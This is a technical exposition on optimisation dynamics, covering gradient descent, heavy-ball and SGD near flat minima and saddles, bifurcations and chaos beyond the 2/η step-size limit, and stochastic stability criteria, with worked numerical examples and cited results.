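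Kassing and Weissmann tested this on the loss g(y − 0.7 sin x), with g(z) = z² + 3 sin² z, whose minima form the curve y = 0.7 sin x. The inequality holds everywhere with μ = 0.176, but close to the curve it holds with μ almost 8. They tuned heavy-ball for four values of μ from 1/32 to 7.5. Tuning for 7.5 gave the fastest final convergence, with a predicted factor of 0.23 per step compared with 0.92 for 1/32, but the method took longer to reach that rate.

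### Minima without curvature

The Morse–Bott property fails at the minimum of xᵏ/k for even k ≥ 4. The minimum is isolated, so no direction is tangent to the set of minima, yet the curvature (k − 1)xᵏ⁻² is zero there. The multiplier is 1 for every step size. The earlier calculation for x⁴/4 carries over: when x is small, each step of gradient descent raises 1/xᵏ⁻² by about (k − 2)η. In the long run, therefore,

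x(t) ≈ ((k − 2)ηt)^(−1/(k−2)).

Each further tenfold reduction in x takes 10ᵏ⁻² times as many steps as the last. The loss falls faster than x, in proportion to t^(−k/(k−2)).

| k | Distance | Loss | Steps from 0.1 to 0.01 with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | t^(−2) | about 5,000 |
| 6 | t^(−1/4) | t^(−3/2) | about 25 million |
| 8 | t^(−1/6) | t^(−4/3) | about 170 billion |

Momentum does not change the exponent. Because the curvature near such a minimum is tiny, heavy-ball again acts like gradient descent with the longer step η/(1 − β). With β = 0.9, it takes about a tenth as many steps to get within a given small distance of the minimum, but each further tenfold reduction in distance multiplies the number of steps by the same factor as in gradient descent. Bai and colleagues prove the exponent −1/(k − 2) for the continuous-time versions of both methods.

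Linear convergence requires the step size to grow as the curvature vanishes. Polyak's step-size rule does this by setting η to (f(x) − f*)/‖∇f(x)‖² at each step, where f* is the minimum value of the loss. On xᵏ/k, each step multiplies x by 1 − 1/k, but the rule requires knowing f*. According to Bai and colleagues, Davis and colleagues (2025) proved linear convergence on a wider class of degenerate losses by adding Polyak steps to gradient descent. Adam's averages can also produce a linear rate, as described earlier.

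The Hessian at a minimum doesn't determine whether a flat direction slows convergence. The losses ½y² and ½y² + ¼x⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin, with curvatures 0 and 1. The first has a line of minima, and gradient descent converges to it linearly. The second has a single minimum, and x approaches it like t^(−1/2), where t is the number of steps. Bai and colleagues cite measurements of trained networks that show many curvatures near zero. To determine whether such directions slow convergence, one also needs to know how the loss behaves beyond second order.

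The same function can show both behaviours. The minima of ½x²y² are the points on the two coordinate axes. At (a, 0) the multipliers are 1 and 1 − ηa², so the Morse–Bott property holds everywhere on the axes except at the origin, where H = 0. Let η = 0.1. An orbit from (1, 1) stays on the diagonal and approaches the origin, taking about 50,000 steps to bring x from 0.1 to 0.01. An orbit from (1, 0.9) converges linearly to a point near (0.43, 0), and its error falls tenfold about every 125 steps. Orbits that start closer to the diagonal end closer to the origin and converge at a slower linear rate.

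## Can the iteration end at a saddle point, or at a minimum too sharp for its step size?

The iteration can end at such a point, but for almost every step size it does so only from a set of starting points with zero volume. If the starting point is drawn at random from an ordinary distribution, such as a Gaussian, the probability of ending there is therefore zero. This holds for fixed points with at least one multiplier of absolute value greater than 1.

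Gradient descent on ½(x² − y²), which has a saddle at the origin, takes (x, y) to ((1 − η)x, (1 + η)y). For η below 2, the x error shrinks at every step while the y error grows. An orbit converges to the saddle only if it starts on the line y = 0, which has zero area. With η = 0.1, the orbit from (1, 10⁻⁶) comes within 0.001 of the saddle around step 69, but y grows to 1 by step 145.

### The surface of orbits that stay

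On other losses the line bends. Adding x²y to the loss changes the update to

((1 − η)x − 2ηxy, (1 + η)y − ηx²).

Near the origin, the starting points that converge to it now lie on a curve y ≈ cx². The next iterate must lie on the same curve, so c(1 − η)² = (1 + η)c − η, which gives c = 1/(3 − η). With η = 0.2, an orbit starting at x = 0.1 converges only if its initial y equals one particular value, about 0.0036.

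The centre-stable manifold theorem generalises this picture. If T has continuous first derivatives and k of the n multipliers at a fixed point x*, with k at least 1, have absolute value greater than 1, then there is a ball around x* and a surface of dimension n − k through x* such that every orbit that stays in the ball for ever lies on the surface. The surface is tangent at x* to the directions of the other multipliers. Since n − k is less than n, it has zero volume.

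At a saddle with a negative curvature λ, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is greater than 1 for every positive η, so the theorem applies. Optimisation researchers call such a point a strict saddle, a term that also covers local maxima with negative curvature, such as the one at 0 on Hofmann's loss.

### From a small ball to every starting point

The theorem applies only within a small ball, but a random start can be anywhere. Lee and colleagues extend it by following orbits backwards. An orbit that converges to x* eventually stays in the ball, so from some step t onwards it lies on the surface W. Its starting point therefore belongs to T⁻ᵗ(W), the set of points that T sends into W after t steps. If T has a smooth inverse, T⁻ᵗ(W) has zero volume because W does. The step t differs between orbits, but there are only countably many sets T⁻ᵗ(W), one for each t = 0, 1, 2, …, so their union, which contains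 every starting point that leads to x*, also has zero volume.

On Hofmann's loss, W is the single point 0, and its pullbacks form the countable set of starting points mentioned earlier, from which the iteration lands on the local maximum.

The same union covers countably many saddles, but saddles can also form a continuum. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, give the example 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z, whose critical points are the line (½, w, 1 − w), each with a curvature of −2√2. They observe that countably many of the balls around the saddles cover all the saddles. An orbit that converges to any saddle eventually stays inside one of these balls. The theorem applies to every orbit that stays in the ball, so the orbit then lies on the surface the theorem gives for that ball, even if the ball is centred on a different saddle.

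### Why the step size matters

Lee and colleagues assume that the curvature of the loss has absolute value at most L in every direction at every point, and that η < 1/L. If T mapped two points x and y to the same point, then x − y would equal η(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)), whose length is at most ηL‖x − y‖. Since ηL < 1, x must equal y. The eigenvalues 1 − ηλ of the Jacobian are also positive everywhere, so T has a smooth inverse.

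Many simple losses, including every cubic polynomial, have no finite L. Panageas and Piliouras therefore require the bound only on an open convex region that T maps into itself. For the loss ½x₁² + ¼x₂⁴ − ½x₂² used by Lee and colleagues, one such region is |x₁| < 1 and |x₂| < 2. The curvatures there are at most 11, and η = 1/12 works.

With larger steps, T can map an entire region to a single point. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks*, use a loss that equals x² when |x| > 2 and ½x⁴ − 3x² + 8 otherwise. With η = ½, every start with |x| > 2 reaches the local maximum at 0 in one step and stays there. With η = 0.49, the orbit from 3 goes to 0.06 and then moves away from the maximum, to 0.24.

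A step that collapses a region onto the surface W is just as bad. In *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points*, Schaeffer and McCalla (2019) consider the function ¼y² − q(y)x², where q falls smoothly from 1 at y = 10 to −1 at y = 30 and is constant outside this interval. The origin is a saddle, and gradient descent started on the line x = 0 converges to it. For y ≥ 30 the curvature in x is 2, so a step with η = ½ sets x to exactly zero, and the orbit then follows the line to the saddle. With η = 0.49, the first step from (1, 30) leaves x = 0.02, which is enough to escape, and x exceeds 1 again at step 10.

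Both collapses happen because some curvature λ satisfies 1 − ηλ = 0 throughout a region. Schaeffer and McCalla prove that gradient descent avoids strict saddles for every η < 2/L if the set of points where some curvature equals 1/η has zero volume and contains no saddle.

*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) shows that almost every step size meets the volume condition automatically, with no upper limit on η. For each x, the determinant of I − ηH(x) is a polynomial in η that equals 1 at η = 0, so at most n step sizes make it zero. The pairs (x, η) with zero determinant therefore have zero volume, and for almost every η the points x with zero determinant have zero volume too. T is locally invertible at all other points, so the preimage under T of any set of zero volume also has zero volume. The paper also uses a stronger version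 of the centre-stable manifold theorem, which does not need T to be invertible near the saddle.

For every loss with continuous second derivatives and almost every η, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle has zero volume. This set includes those from which it lands exactly on a saddle after finitely many steps. The two collapsing examples show that the result can fail for particular values of η, but changing η slightly removes the problem.

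### Other optimisers

The argument requires that an optimiser's map never send a region of positive volume to a set of zero volume, and that strict saddles be unstable fixed points. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2017) verify both conditions for several methods in *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points*. One of these is the proximal point method, which uses the gradient at the endpoint of each step and has multipliers 1/(1 + ηλ). For η < 1/L the multipliers are all positive, so the map preserves positive volume, and any negative curvature λ gives a multiplier above 1, so strict saddles are unstable.

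Coordinate descent, which updates one parameter at a time, is harder to analyse because the Jacobian of a full sweep is a product of matrices and need not be symmetric. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues track eᵀHe, which is twice the change in loss that a small error e causes. If e starts along a direction of negative curvature, this quantity is negative. No coordinate step raises it, and each full sweep multiplies it by at least a fixed factor above 1, so e must grow. The step size must be below 1 divided by the largest absolute diagonal entry of the Hessian, a limit that can be much larger than 1/L.

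Saddle avoidance also holds under suitable conditions when the step size follows a preset schedule. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) covers several schedules, including cosine decay, which lowers the step size along a cosine curve. The theorem requires the step sizes to sum to infinity. Near a saddle, each step stretches the unstable directions by a factor of at least 1 + cη_t for some c > 0, and the product of these factors grows without limit only if the sum is infinite.

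A line search is harder to analyse because its step size depends on the current point x. It tries a large step and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the loss falls enough, so a tiny change in x can change the step abruptly. Musat and Boumal modify the search so that, once the gradient is small, it starts from the last accepted step size instead of the original large one. On a convergent orbit, the step size then eventually stays constant. Since only countably many step sizes are possible, the starts that lead to a strict saddle still form a countable union of zero-volume sets, and so have zero volume, for almost every initial step size.

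For heavy-ball, O'Neill and Wright (2017), in *Behavior of Accelerated Gradient Methods Near Critical Points of Nonconvex Functions*, apply the theorem to the pair of current and previous iterates. The polynomial p(z) is β at z = 0 and ηλ at z = 1, so a negative curvature gives one multiplier between 0 and 1 and one above 1. The map is invertible for every step size when β > 0, because one can solve the update for the previous iterate:

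x(t−1) = x(t) + (x(t) − x(t+1) − η∇f(x(t)))/β.

However, heavy-ball normally starts at rest, with the two iterates equal. Those states form an n-dimensional subspace of the 2n-dimensional state space. This subspace has zero volume, so a theorem about almost every state could fail for all of these states. O'Neill and Wright avoid this problem by shifting the previous iterate by a small random amount. They have only a local result for starts at rest. In the linear approximation, such a start stays near the saddle only if its error has no component along any direction of negative curvature.

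### Minima that are too sharp

The argument needs only one multiplier outside the unit circle, so it also applies to minima with ηλmax > 2. Musat and Boumal's general theorem covers all unstable fixed points. So for almost every η, the set of starting points from which gradient descent converges to a minimum with sharpness above 2/η has zero volume. If a run from a random start converges to a minimum, that minimum almost surely has sharpness at most 2/η.

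On Hofmann's loss with η = 1.5, both minima repel nearby orbits, but the exceptional start (√33 − 3)/6 ≈ 0.4574 lands exactly on 1 and stays there. An orbit starting at 0.46 reaches 1.004 after one step and then moves away from 1.

A large enough η can make every minimum unstable, as happens for ½(1 − xy)² when η > 1. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates* extends this to linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn, trained with squared error. The global minima of the loss form a smooth surface, and every positive curvature grows without limit far out along it. The smallest positive curvature therefore has a positive lower bound over the whole surface. Once 2/η is below that bound, every global minimum is unstable, and from almost every starting point gradient descent fails to converge to one.

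For other losses, the paper requires that every global minimum have curvature above a fixed positive number c in some direction. It also assumes that the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near each point, but Musat and Boumal's result makes this assumption unnecessary. Under these conditions, for almost every η > 2/c, gradient descent fails to converge to a global minimum from almost every starting point. The loss ½(y² − x²)² does not meet the curvature condition, because its sharpness at a minimum (a, a) is 8a², which tends to zero as a does. For every step size, some of its minima are therefore flat enough to be stable.

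This condition is hard to check for realistic networks, so Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar ran experiments. They trained networks of several depths, with 32 units in each hidden layer, to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. With a smooth activation function, squared error and exact gradients, no run converged for η > 1. This fits the theorem but does not test the predicted threshold, because nobody knows the smallest sharpness among these networks' minima.

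The loss of a ReLU network has kinks, so it lacks the continuous second derivatives that Musat and Boumal assume. In their later paper, Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar prove that for almost every step size the gradient descent map still does not collapse a region to zero volume. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, and steps that use a random batch. To rule out convergence to saddles or sharp minima, one must also show that the set of these points has zero volume. For networks with more parameters than training examples, researchers have shown this only for smooth activation functions.

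### Flat saddles and slow escapes

A saddle without negative curvature can attract a region of positive volume. Musat and Boumal give the example of x³, which has zero curvature at its critical point, 0. Gradient descent takes x to x − 3ηx², so every start between 0 and 1/(3η) converges to 0, although the loss keeps falling for negative x. Lee and colleagues point out that some restriction, such as requiring negative curvature at every saddle, is unavoidable because deciding whether a critical point with a degenerate Hessian is a minimum is NP-hard in general. They list several problems whose saddles are all strict, including principal component analysis and phase retrieval, which reconstructs a signal from magnitudes alone. Deep networks can have saddles that are not strict. For example, the three-weight loss ½(1 − xyz)² has a saddle at the origin where the entire Hessian is zero.

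An iteration that does not converge to a strict saddle can still take a long time to move away from it. On ½(x² − δy²), gradient descent with η = 1 takes about ln(1/ε)/δ steps to bring y from ε to 1 when δ is small. O'Neill and Wright show that heavy-ball with η = 3 and β = 1 − 3δ has a multiplier of 1 + √(3δ) along y, so it takes about ln(2/ε)/√(3δ) steps. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 10⁻⁶, heavy-ball takes 90 steps, compared with 1,389 for gradient descent.

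A random start is rarely very close to the surface W, so a single strict saddle usually delays the iteration by only a moderate number of steps. But according to Musat and Boumal, Du and colleagues (2017) showed that escaping can take exponentially many steps from some regions of positive volume. Such delays can build up along a chain of saddles. Suppose that the way out of each saddle is a direction in which errors halve at every step while the orbit is near the earlier saddles, then grow by 10% per step once that direction becomes unstable. Undoing t halvings takes about 7.3t steps, so a wait of 20 steps at the first saddle leads to waits of about 145 at the second and 1,200 at the third. Schaeffer and McCalla leave open how likely such delays are for a particular model. Adding random noise in every direction prevents them, and Musat and Boumal cite proofs that noisy methods reach approximate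 minima in polynomial time.

An orbit that avoids one critical point need not converge to another. Lee and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to a local minimum with probability one if η < 1/L, the orbit stays bounded, the saddles are strict and isolated, and the loss is analytic. If η is so large that every minimum is unstable, and all other critical points are strict saddles, an orbit from a random starting point almost surely does not converge, so it either diverges or keeps moving for ever.

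## What happens when a multiplier passes minus one?

When η exceeds 2/λmax, the multiplier 1 − ηλmax falls below −1, and errors along the direction of greatest curvature change sign and grow at each step. Depending on the third and fourth derivatives of the loss at the minimum, nearby orbits either settle into alternating between two points, one on each side of the minimum, or leave the neighbourhood.

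### The criterion in one variable

Take a loss of one variable, and let f″, f‴ and f⁗ stand for its derivatives at the minimum. One step of gradient descent takes a small error e to

(1 − ηf″)e − (η/2)f‴e² − (η/6)f⁗e³,

plus smaller terms. A period-two orbit is a pair of fixed points of the two-step map, so apply this step twice. At the limit η = 2/f″ the terms in e² cancel, which leaves

e − (2Δ/(3(f″)²))e³, where Δ = 3(f‴)² − f″f⁗.

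Now move η slightly away from the limit and write δ for ηf″ − 2. The first term becomes about (1 + 2δ)e, because the multiplier is −(1 + δ) and two steps square it. Besides e = 0, the two-step map then has fixed points where

e² ≈ 3(f″)²δ/Δ.

If Δ is positive, this pair exists just past the limit, where δ > 0. The derivative of the two-step map at the pair is about 1 − 4δ, which is below 1, so the orbit attracts nearby iterates. If Δ is negative, the pair exists just below the limit, where the same derivative is above 1, so the orbit repels them. As η rises to the limit, this repelling pair approaches the minimum. Past the limit, there is no nearby orbit to attract the iterates, and they move away from the minimum.

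A bifurcation is a change in the fixed points or periodic orbits of a map, or in their stability, as a parameter varies. The one described here is a flip, or period-doubling, bifurcation. Chen and Bruna (2022) found the condition Δ > 0 for gradient descent in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) proves that when this condition holds and η is slightly past the limit, gradient descent converges to the two-point orbit from every starting point close enough to the minimum, except the minimum itself.

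### The double well

On Hofmann's loss ¼(x² − 1)², the derivatives at x = 1 are 2, 6 and 6, so Δ = 3 × 36 − 2 × 6 = 96. The step-size limit is η = 1. At this step size the multiplier is −1 and the linear test is inconclusive, but the cubic term still makes orbits converge to the minimum. The distance from the minimum shrinks like 1/(4√t), so it is about 0.025 after 100 steps and 0.0025 after 10,000.

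For η > 1, Hofmann solves for the orbit exactly:

x = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)).

With η = 1.1, the iterates alternate between 0.815 and 1.116, and the loss alternates between 0.028 and 0.015. The curvatures at these points are 0.99 and 2.74, on either side of 2/η = 1.82. Hofmann proves that the two curvatures always straddle 2/η. If η later drops below 1, the minimum becomes attracting again and the iterates converge to it.

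The two-step map has derivative 9 − 2(1 + η)² at these points. It reaches −1 at η = √5 − 1, so the orbit itself then undergoes a flip, and a cycle of four points replaces it. Further doublings follow at ever shorter intervals:

| η | Typical behaviour of bounded orbits |
|---|---|
| below 1 | converge to −1 or 1 |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternate between two points around one minimum |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | cycle through 4, 8, 16, … points around one minimum |
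| 1.302 to 1.598 | chaotic around one minimum, with intervals of η that give regular cycles |
| 1.598 to 2 | chaotic across both minima, again with such intervals |

Chaos means that orbits stay bounded but nearby ones separate exponentially. At η = 2, substituting x = √2 cos θ turns the update into exactly x(t+1) = −√2 cos 3θ, so each step triples the angle and any error in it. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore grows to about 1 after 21 steps. For η > 2, nearly all orbits diverge.

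An orbit near the minimum at 1 stays in that well until the step size η exceeds √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. Above this threshold, the largest overshoot passes √(1 + 1/η), the point from which one step lands on the local maximum at 0, and iterates begin to cross between the two wells.

Chaos of this kind also occurs in larger problems. According to *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026), Kong and Tao proved that gradient descent is chaotic on losses with structure at several scales when η is not small enough. The irregular motion can carry an orbit out of a local minimum without random noise.

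Hofmann also treats a chain of 2n weights, all equal to x, whose product should be 1. The limit is then η = 1/n. If η = c/n and n grows, the product u follows a map that no longer depends on n:

u ← u exp(−2cu(u − 1)).

In the limiting map, the minimum loses stability at c = 1, and a period-doubling cascade follows. Unlike the map for two weights, the limiting map cannot diverge, because it sends a very large u to nearly zero. At finite depth, the iterates can still diverge from large enough starting values.

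### The same curvature with the opposite outcome

The loss x²/2 + x⁴/4 has f″ = 1, f‴ = 0 and f⁗ = 6 at x = 0, so Δ = −6. For η < 2, the points ±√(2/η − 1) form a repelling orbit that bounds the basin of attraction. At η = 2 they merge at the minimum and the basin vanishes. For η ≥ 2, every start other than 0 diverges.

Changing the sign of the quartic term gives x²/2 − x⁴/4, for which Δ = 6. The minimum has the same curvature and the same step-size limit of 2, so the linear test gives the same result for both losses. Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, ran gradient descent on both from random starts between −1 and 1. On x²/2 + x⁴/4 it diverged as soon as η passed 2. On x²/2 − x⁴/4 it settled into stable cycles past η = 2, became chaotic as η increased further, and diverged only past η = 4.

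On x²/2 − x⁴/4, the curvature falls on both sides of the minimum. An iterate that swings too far reaches a region of lower curvature, where the step is too short to increase the swing. A large third derivative also helps to limit the swing, because the curvature is then lower on one side and the centre of the oscillation shifts towards that side. On the double well with η = 1.1, the centre is 0.965 instead of 1.

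Squared error often gives a positive Δ. Chen and Bruna show this under mild conditions on the function g in the loss ½(g(x) − y)². At an exact fit,

Δ = 4(g′)²(6(g″)² − g′g‴).

The bracket is positive everywhere for g = tanh, a common activation function. If g is linear, the loss is quadratic and Δ is zero, so orbits past the limit diverge. For g = x + x³ with target y = 0, Δ is negative because g gets steeper on both sides of the minimum.

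### Several parameters

Litman's function f(x) + f(y) − ‖x − y‖²/(2η), whose critical points are the fixed points and period-two orbits of gradient descent, also gives the size of the orbits near a minimum with an invertible Hessian. Write the two points as m − a and m + a. Setting both gradients to zero gives one equation for the centre m and one for the half-swing a:

∇f(m + a) + ∇f(m − a) = 0, ∇f(m + a) − ∇f(m − a) = (4/η)a.

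Let v be the unit eigenvector with the largest curvature, and suppose that the iterate swings a small distance p to either side along v. Let cᵢ be the rate at which the curvature along v changes as x moves along the i-th eigenvector, whose curvature is λᵢ. The first equation shifts the centre by −p²cᵢ/(2λᵢ) along that eigenvector, towards points where the curvature along v is lower. If q is the fourth derivative along v, the second equation becomes

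λmax − (p²/6)(3Σcᵢ²/λᵢ − q) = 2/η.

The left side is the curvature averaged over the swing. Past the limit, λmax exceeds 2/η, so an orbit exists only if the bracket is positive. The swing p then grows like the square root of the distance past the limit. With one variable, the bracket is Δ/f″.

Mulayoff and Stich prove that a stable period-two orbit appears near the minimum just past the limit exactly when

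3Σcᵢ²/λᵢ > q.

The proof assumes that all curvatures at the minimum are positive, that only one direction, v, has the largest curvature, and that the loss has four derivatives there. Errors in all other directions shrink, so the proof can reduce the motion to a one-dimensional curve tangent to v.

The sum covers every direction, including those in which the iterate is stable. Chen and Bruna had suggested that the term for v alone must exceed q. Mulayoff and Stich refute this with the loss

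½x₁² + (1/10)x₂² + bx₁²x₂ + (1/10)x₁⁴.

The steepest direction is x₁, and the stability limit is η = 2. The loss has no x₁³ term, so v contributes nothing to the sum, and q = 2.4. Moving along x₂ changes the curvature along x₁ at rate 2b, and the curvature along x₂ is 0.2, so the sum is 3 × 4b²/0.2 = 60b². This exceeds 2.4 when |b| > 0.2. In the reported runs, gradient descent settled into a two-point orbit for |b| > 0.2 and diverged for |b| < 0.2.

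Litman also applies the functional to two-layer linear networks, leaving out the flat directions. If the largest singular value σ₁ of the target matrix is unique, the orbit appears just past η = 1/σ₁, and its size does not depend on the network's width.

Litman's analysis also says something about orbits that never settle. If d is a step and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by

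−(‖d‖²/(2η))(2 − ηr).

Summing the per-step changes in the loss over an orbit gives the total change. If the loss stays bounded while the squared step lengths add up to infinity, the average of r, weighted by ‖d‖², must tend to 2/η. This holds for both the two-point orbit and the chaotic orbits on the double well.

### Momentum and a slowly rising sharpness

For heavy-ball, a multiplier reaches −1 when ηλmax = 2(1 + β). If the iterates alternate between x and y, the update reads

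(1 + β)(y − x) = −η∇f(x),

so the period-two orbits of heavy-ball with step η are those of gradient descent with step η/(1 + β). The criterion for a stable orbit just past the limit is therefore the same.

The iterates may not converge to a stable orbit even when one exists. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (Itin, 2026) studies momentum on a quadratic loss, with a rule that shortens large steps. Without the rule, the method diverges past the stability limit. Adding the rule creates a two-point orbit that attracts nearby states. But with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, some versions of the rule that cap the step length can still send iterates to a four-point cycle or into chaos.

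Itin also considers a sharpness that rises gradually while η stays fixed. The error shrinks while the sharpness is below the limit, so it must grow back before the oscillation becomes visible. For a very slow rise with a momentum coefficient of 0.9, an orbit that starts with the sharpness at half the limit leaves the minimum only when the sharpness is 8% above the limit. An orbit that starts at a tenth of the limit leaves at 11.8% above. Noise removes this delay by keeping the error from becoming very small.

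### Drift along a surface of minima

On a surface of minima, gradient descent can oscillate across the surface while it drifts along it. Suppose that the iterates alternate at a small distance p on either side of the surface, along the steepest direction v. At both points, the gradient has a component along the surface of about ½p²∇λmax, where ∇λmax is the gradient of the sharpness along the surface. This component has the same sign on both sides because it depends on p². Each step therefore moves the iterate along the surface by

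−½ηp²∇λmax,

which is a step of gradient descent on the sharpness, with step size ½ηp². On ½(1 − xy)², this drift is what shrinks x² − y² by the factor 1 − η²r² per step, where r = 1 − xy is the error.

For example, let η = 0.2, so that the limit on the sharpness is 10, and start with r = 0.01 near a minimum of sharpness 10.2. The error grows by about 4% per step at first, and the drift speeds up as the error grows. |r| peaks at about 0.14, when the sharpness has fallen to 10. The drift continues while the oscillation dies out, and the orbit converges to a minimum with sharpness of about 9.8.

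Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, proves convergence in a general setting. Take a minimum x* on the surface and set η to exactly 2/λmax, with λmax measured at x*. The theorem assumes that

- the loss has four continuous derivatives;
- every minimum on the surface has a single steepest direction;
- the surface has the Morse–Bott property;
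- the criterion 3Σcᵢ²/λᵢ > q holds at x*, with the sum over only the positive curvatures;
- the sharpness changes along the surface at x*.

Gradient descent then converges to some minimum on the surface from every start close enough to x*. Because the sharpness changes at x*, these starts include points near minima that are too sharp for η. When the criterion holds, the oscillation stays bounded while the drift lowers the sharpness.

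For ½(1 − xy)², the difference between the two sides of the criterion is 96/(x² + y²)², which is positive on the whole curve xy = 1. The sharpness varies along the curve at every point except the two flattest, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The theorem therefore covers the example with sharpness 10.2.

How far below the limit the sharpness ends depends on the loss. For ½(1 − xy)², a small excess over the limit turns into a shortfall of about the same size. In the earlier paper, Gan studies losses of the form l(xy) where l itself has Δ > 0 at its minimum. The iterates first approach the two-point orbit, then follow it as it shrinks with the falling sharpness, and finally converge. If the initial sharpness is far enough above 2/η, and η is small, the final sharpness is about

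2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/Δ,

which does not depend on the start. For l(z) = ¼(z² − 1)² and η = 0.01, that is 199.995 against a limit of 200. Cross-entropy with two classes also satisfies the condition.

At the flattest minimum the sharpness has no slope, so Gan's theorem does not apply there. MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, treat this case for squared error with a single output. On the curve xy = 1, the flattest minima have sharpness 2, and their results distinguish three cases for η close to 1:

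- For η below 1, the orbit may oscillate for a while, but it then converges linearly to a minimum that is not quite the flattest.
- At η = 1 it converges to the flattest minimum, with both the oscillation and x² − y² shrinking like 1/√t.
- For η slightly above 1 it converges linearly to a two-point orbit through the flattest minimum. With η = 1.1, this orbit alternates between (0.815, 0.815) and (1.116, 1.116), the same values as on the double well.

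MacDonald and Vidal (2026), in *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, repair a flawed step in the 2025 proof and extend all three results to several outputs, where the flattest minima can form a surface. They assume, among other things, that the criterion is positive at the flattest minima and that sharpness rises quadratically away from them. They prove that these assumptions hold for products of any number of matrices if no layer is narrower than the output and the target matrix has full rank and a unique largest singular value.

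### Why would a neural network meet these assumptions?

Nobody has proved that the minima of realistic networks satisfy the criterion. Gan reports that experiments suggest they do, but knows of no theory that explains it. For squared error with a single output F, the calculation for g above carries over, with derivatives taken along the unit vector v in the direction of ∇F. At an exact fit, the criterion is

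6(F_vv)² > ‖∇F‖F_vvv,

where F_vv and F_vvv are the second and third derivatives of F along v. It holds if the output curves along its own gradient and the third derivative is not too large. That makes a positive value plausible, but nothing in the training objective enforces it.

The other assumptions can fail too, because ReLU networks lack the four derivatives and a network can have several steep directions at once. Farid finds several curvatures above 2/η in a small transformer. Mulayoff and Stich expect richer motion when several multipliers are close to the unit circle, but leave that case open. Gan's theorem also assumes that the orbit starts near the limit, and does not explain why a network's sharpness rises to 2/η.

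## Does the test survive random gradients?

Near an interpolating minimum, one that fits every training example, a step of stochastic gradient descent turns a small error e into roughly Me, with

M = I − ηH(batch),

where H(batch) is the Hessian of the loss on the random batch used for that step. M changes at random from step to step, so the spectral radius of one such matrix no longer decides whether the error shrinks. There is still a spectral-radius test for the average squared error, but it needs a larger matrix, and individual runs can converge at step sizes that fail it.

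### Three limits on the step size

Suppose there are two training examples, with losses ½x² and (3/2)x², and each step uses one of them with equal chance. The curvature h of the chosen loss is 1 or 3, and the step multiplies x by 1 − ηh. The average loss has curvature 2, so gradient descent on both examples at once converges for η < 1. With random steps, convergence can mean three things:

- Stability in the mean: the average of x(t) over all possible runs tends to zero. Each step multiplies this average by 1 − 2η, so the limit is η < 1.
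- Stability in the mean square: the average of x(t)² tends to zero. Each step multiplies it by ½(1 − η)² + ½(1 − 3η)² = 1 − 4η + 5η², which is below 1 for η < 0.8.
- Stability for almost every run: x(t) tends to zero with probability one. The logarithm of |x(t)| is a sum of terms ln|1 − ηh|, one per step, so by the law of large numbers a run converges if the average term is negative. Here that means |(1 − η)(1 − 3η)| < 1, or η < 4/3.

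The table gives the factor per step for each quantity. For a typical run it is the geometric mean of the two possible sizes.

| η | Possible factors | Average of x | Average of x² | Typical size of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.1, −1.7 | −0.8 | 1.45 | 0.41 |
| 1.2 | −0.2, −2.6 | −1.4 | 3.4 | 0.72 |
| 1.4 | −0.4, −3.2 | −1.8 | 5.2 | 1.13 |

At η = 0.9 a typical run converges quickly, but the average of x² after 100 steps is about 10¹⁶ times its initial value. About 71% of that average comes from the one sequence in which all 100 draws give curvature 3, which has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

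Mean-square stability implies both stability in the mean and convergence of typical runs, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. Stability in the mean does not imply that typical runs converge. With curvatures 1 and 9 and η = 0.39, the average of x shrinks in magnitude by 5% per step only because runs on opposite sides of zero cancel, while a typical |x| grows by 24% per step. Typical runs in this example converge only for η below 0.262 or between 0.850 and 1.111.

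### Typical runs with many parameters

With several parameters, the Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average change in ln‖e(t)‖ per step. The matrices M need not commute, so their eigenvalues do not generally determine the exponent, but simulations can estimate it. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that stochastic gradient descent is stable in probability at a point exactly when the exponent there is negative.

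*A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* presents a theorem by Chemnitz and Engel for the full nonlinear iteration. A global minimum that fits every example is locally stable if its exponent is negative and unstable if its exponent is positive. The theorem assumes a regularity condition that generic global minima satisfy. It does not determine stability when the exponent is zero, just as linearisation does not when ρ(J) = 1 for a fixed map.

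In the scalar example, a run can stay close to the minimum even though the mean square grows. For η = 0.9, the average of |1 − ηh|^1.25 is just below 1, so |x|^1.25 does not grow on average. The probability that such a non-negative quantity ever exceeds K times its starting value is at most 1/K. The probability that x ever gets more than z times its starting distance from zero is therefore at most z^(−1.25), which is less than 1 in 5,000 for z = 1000. Starting close enough to the minimum makes the probability of leaving the region where the linear approximation holds arbitrarily small.

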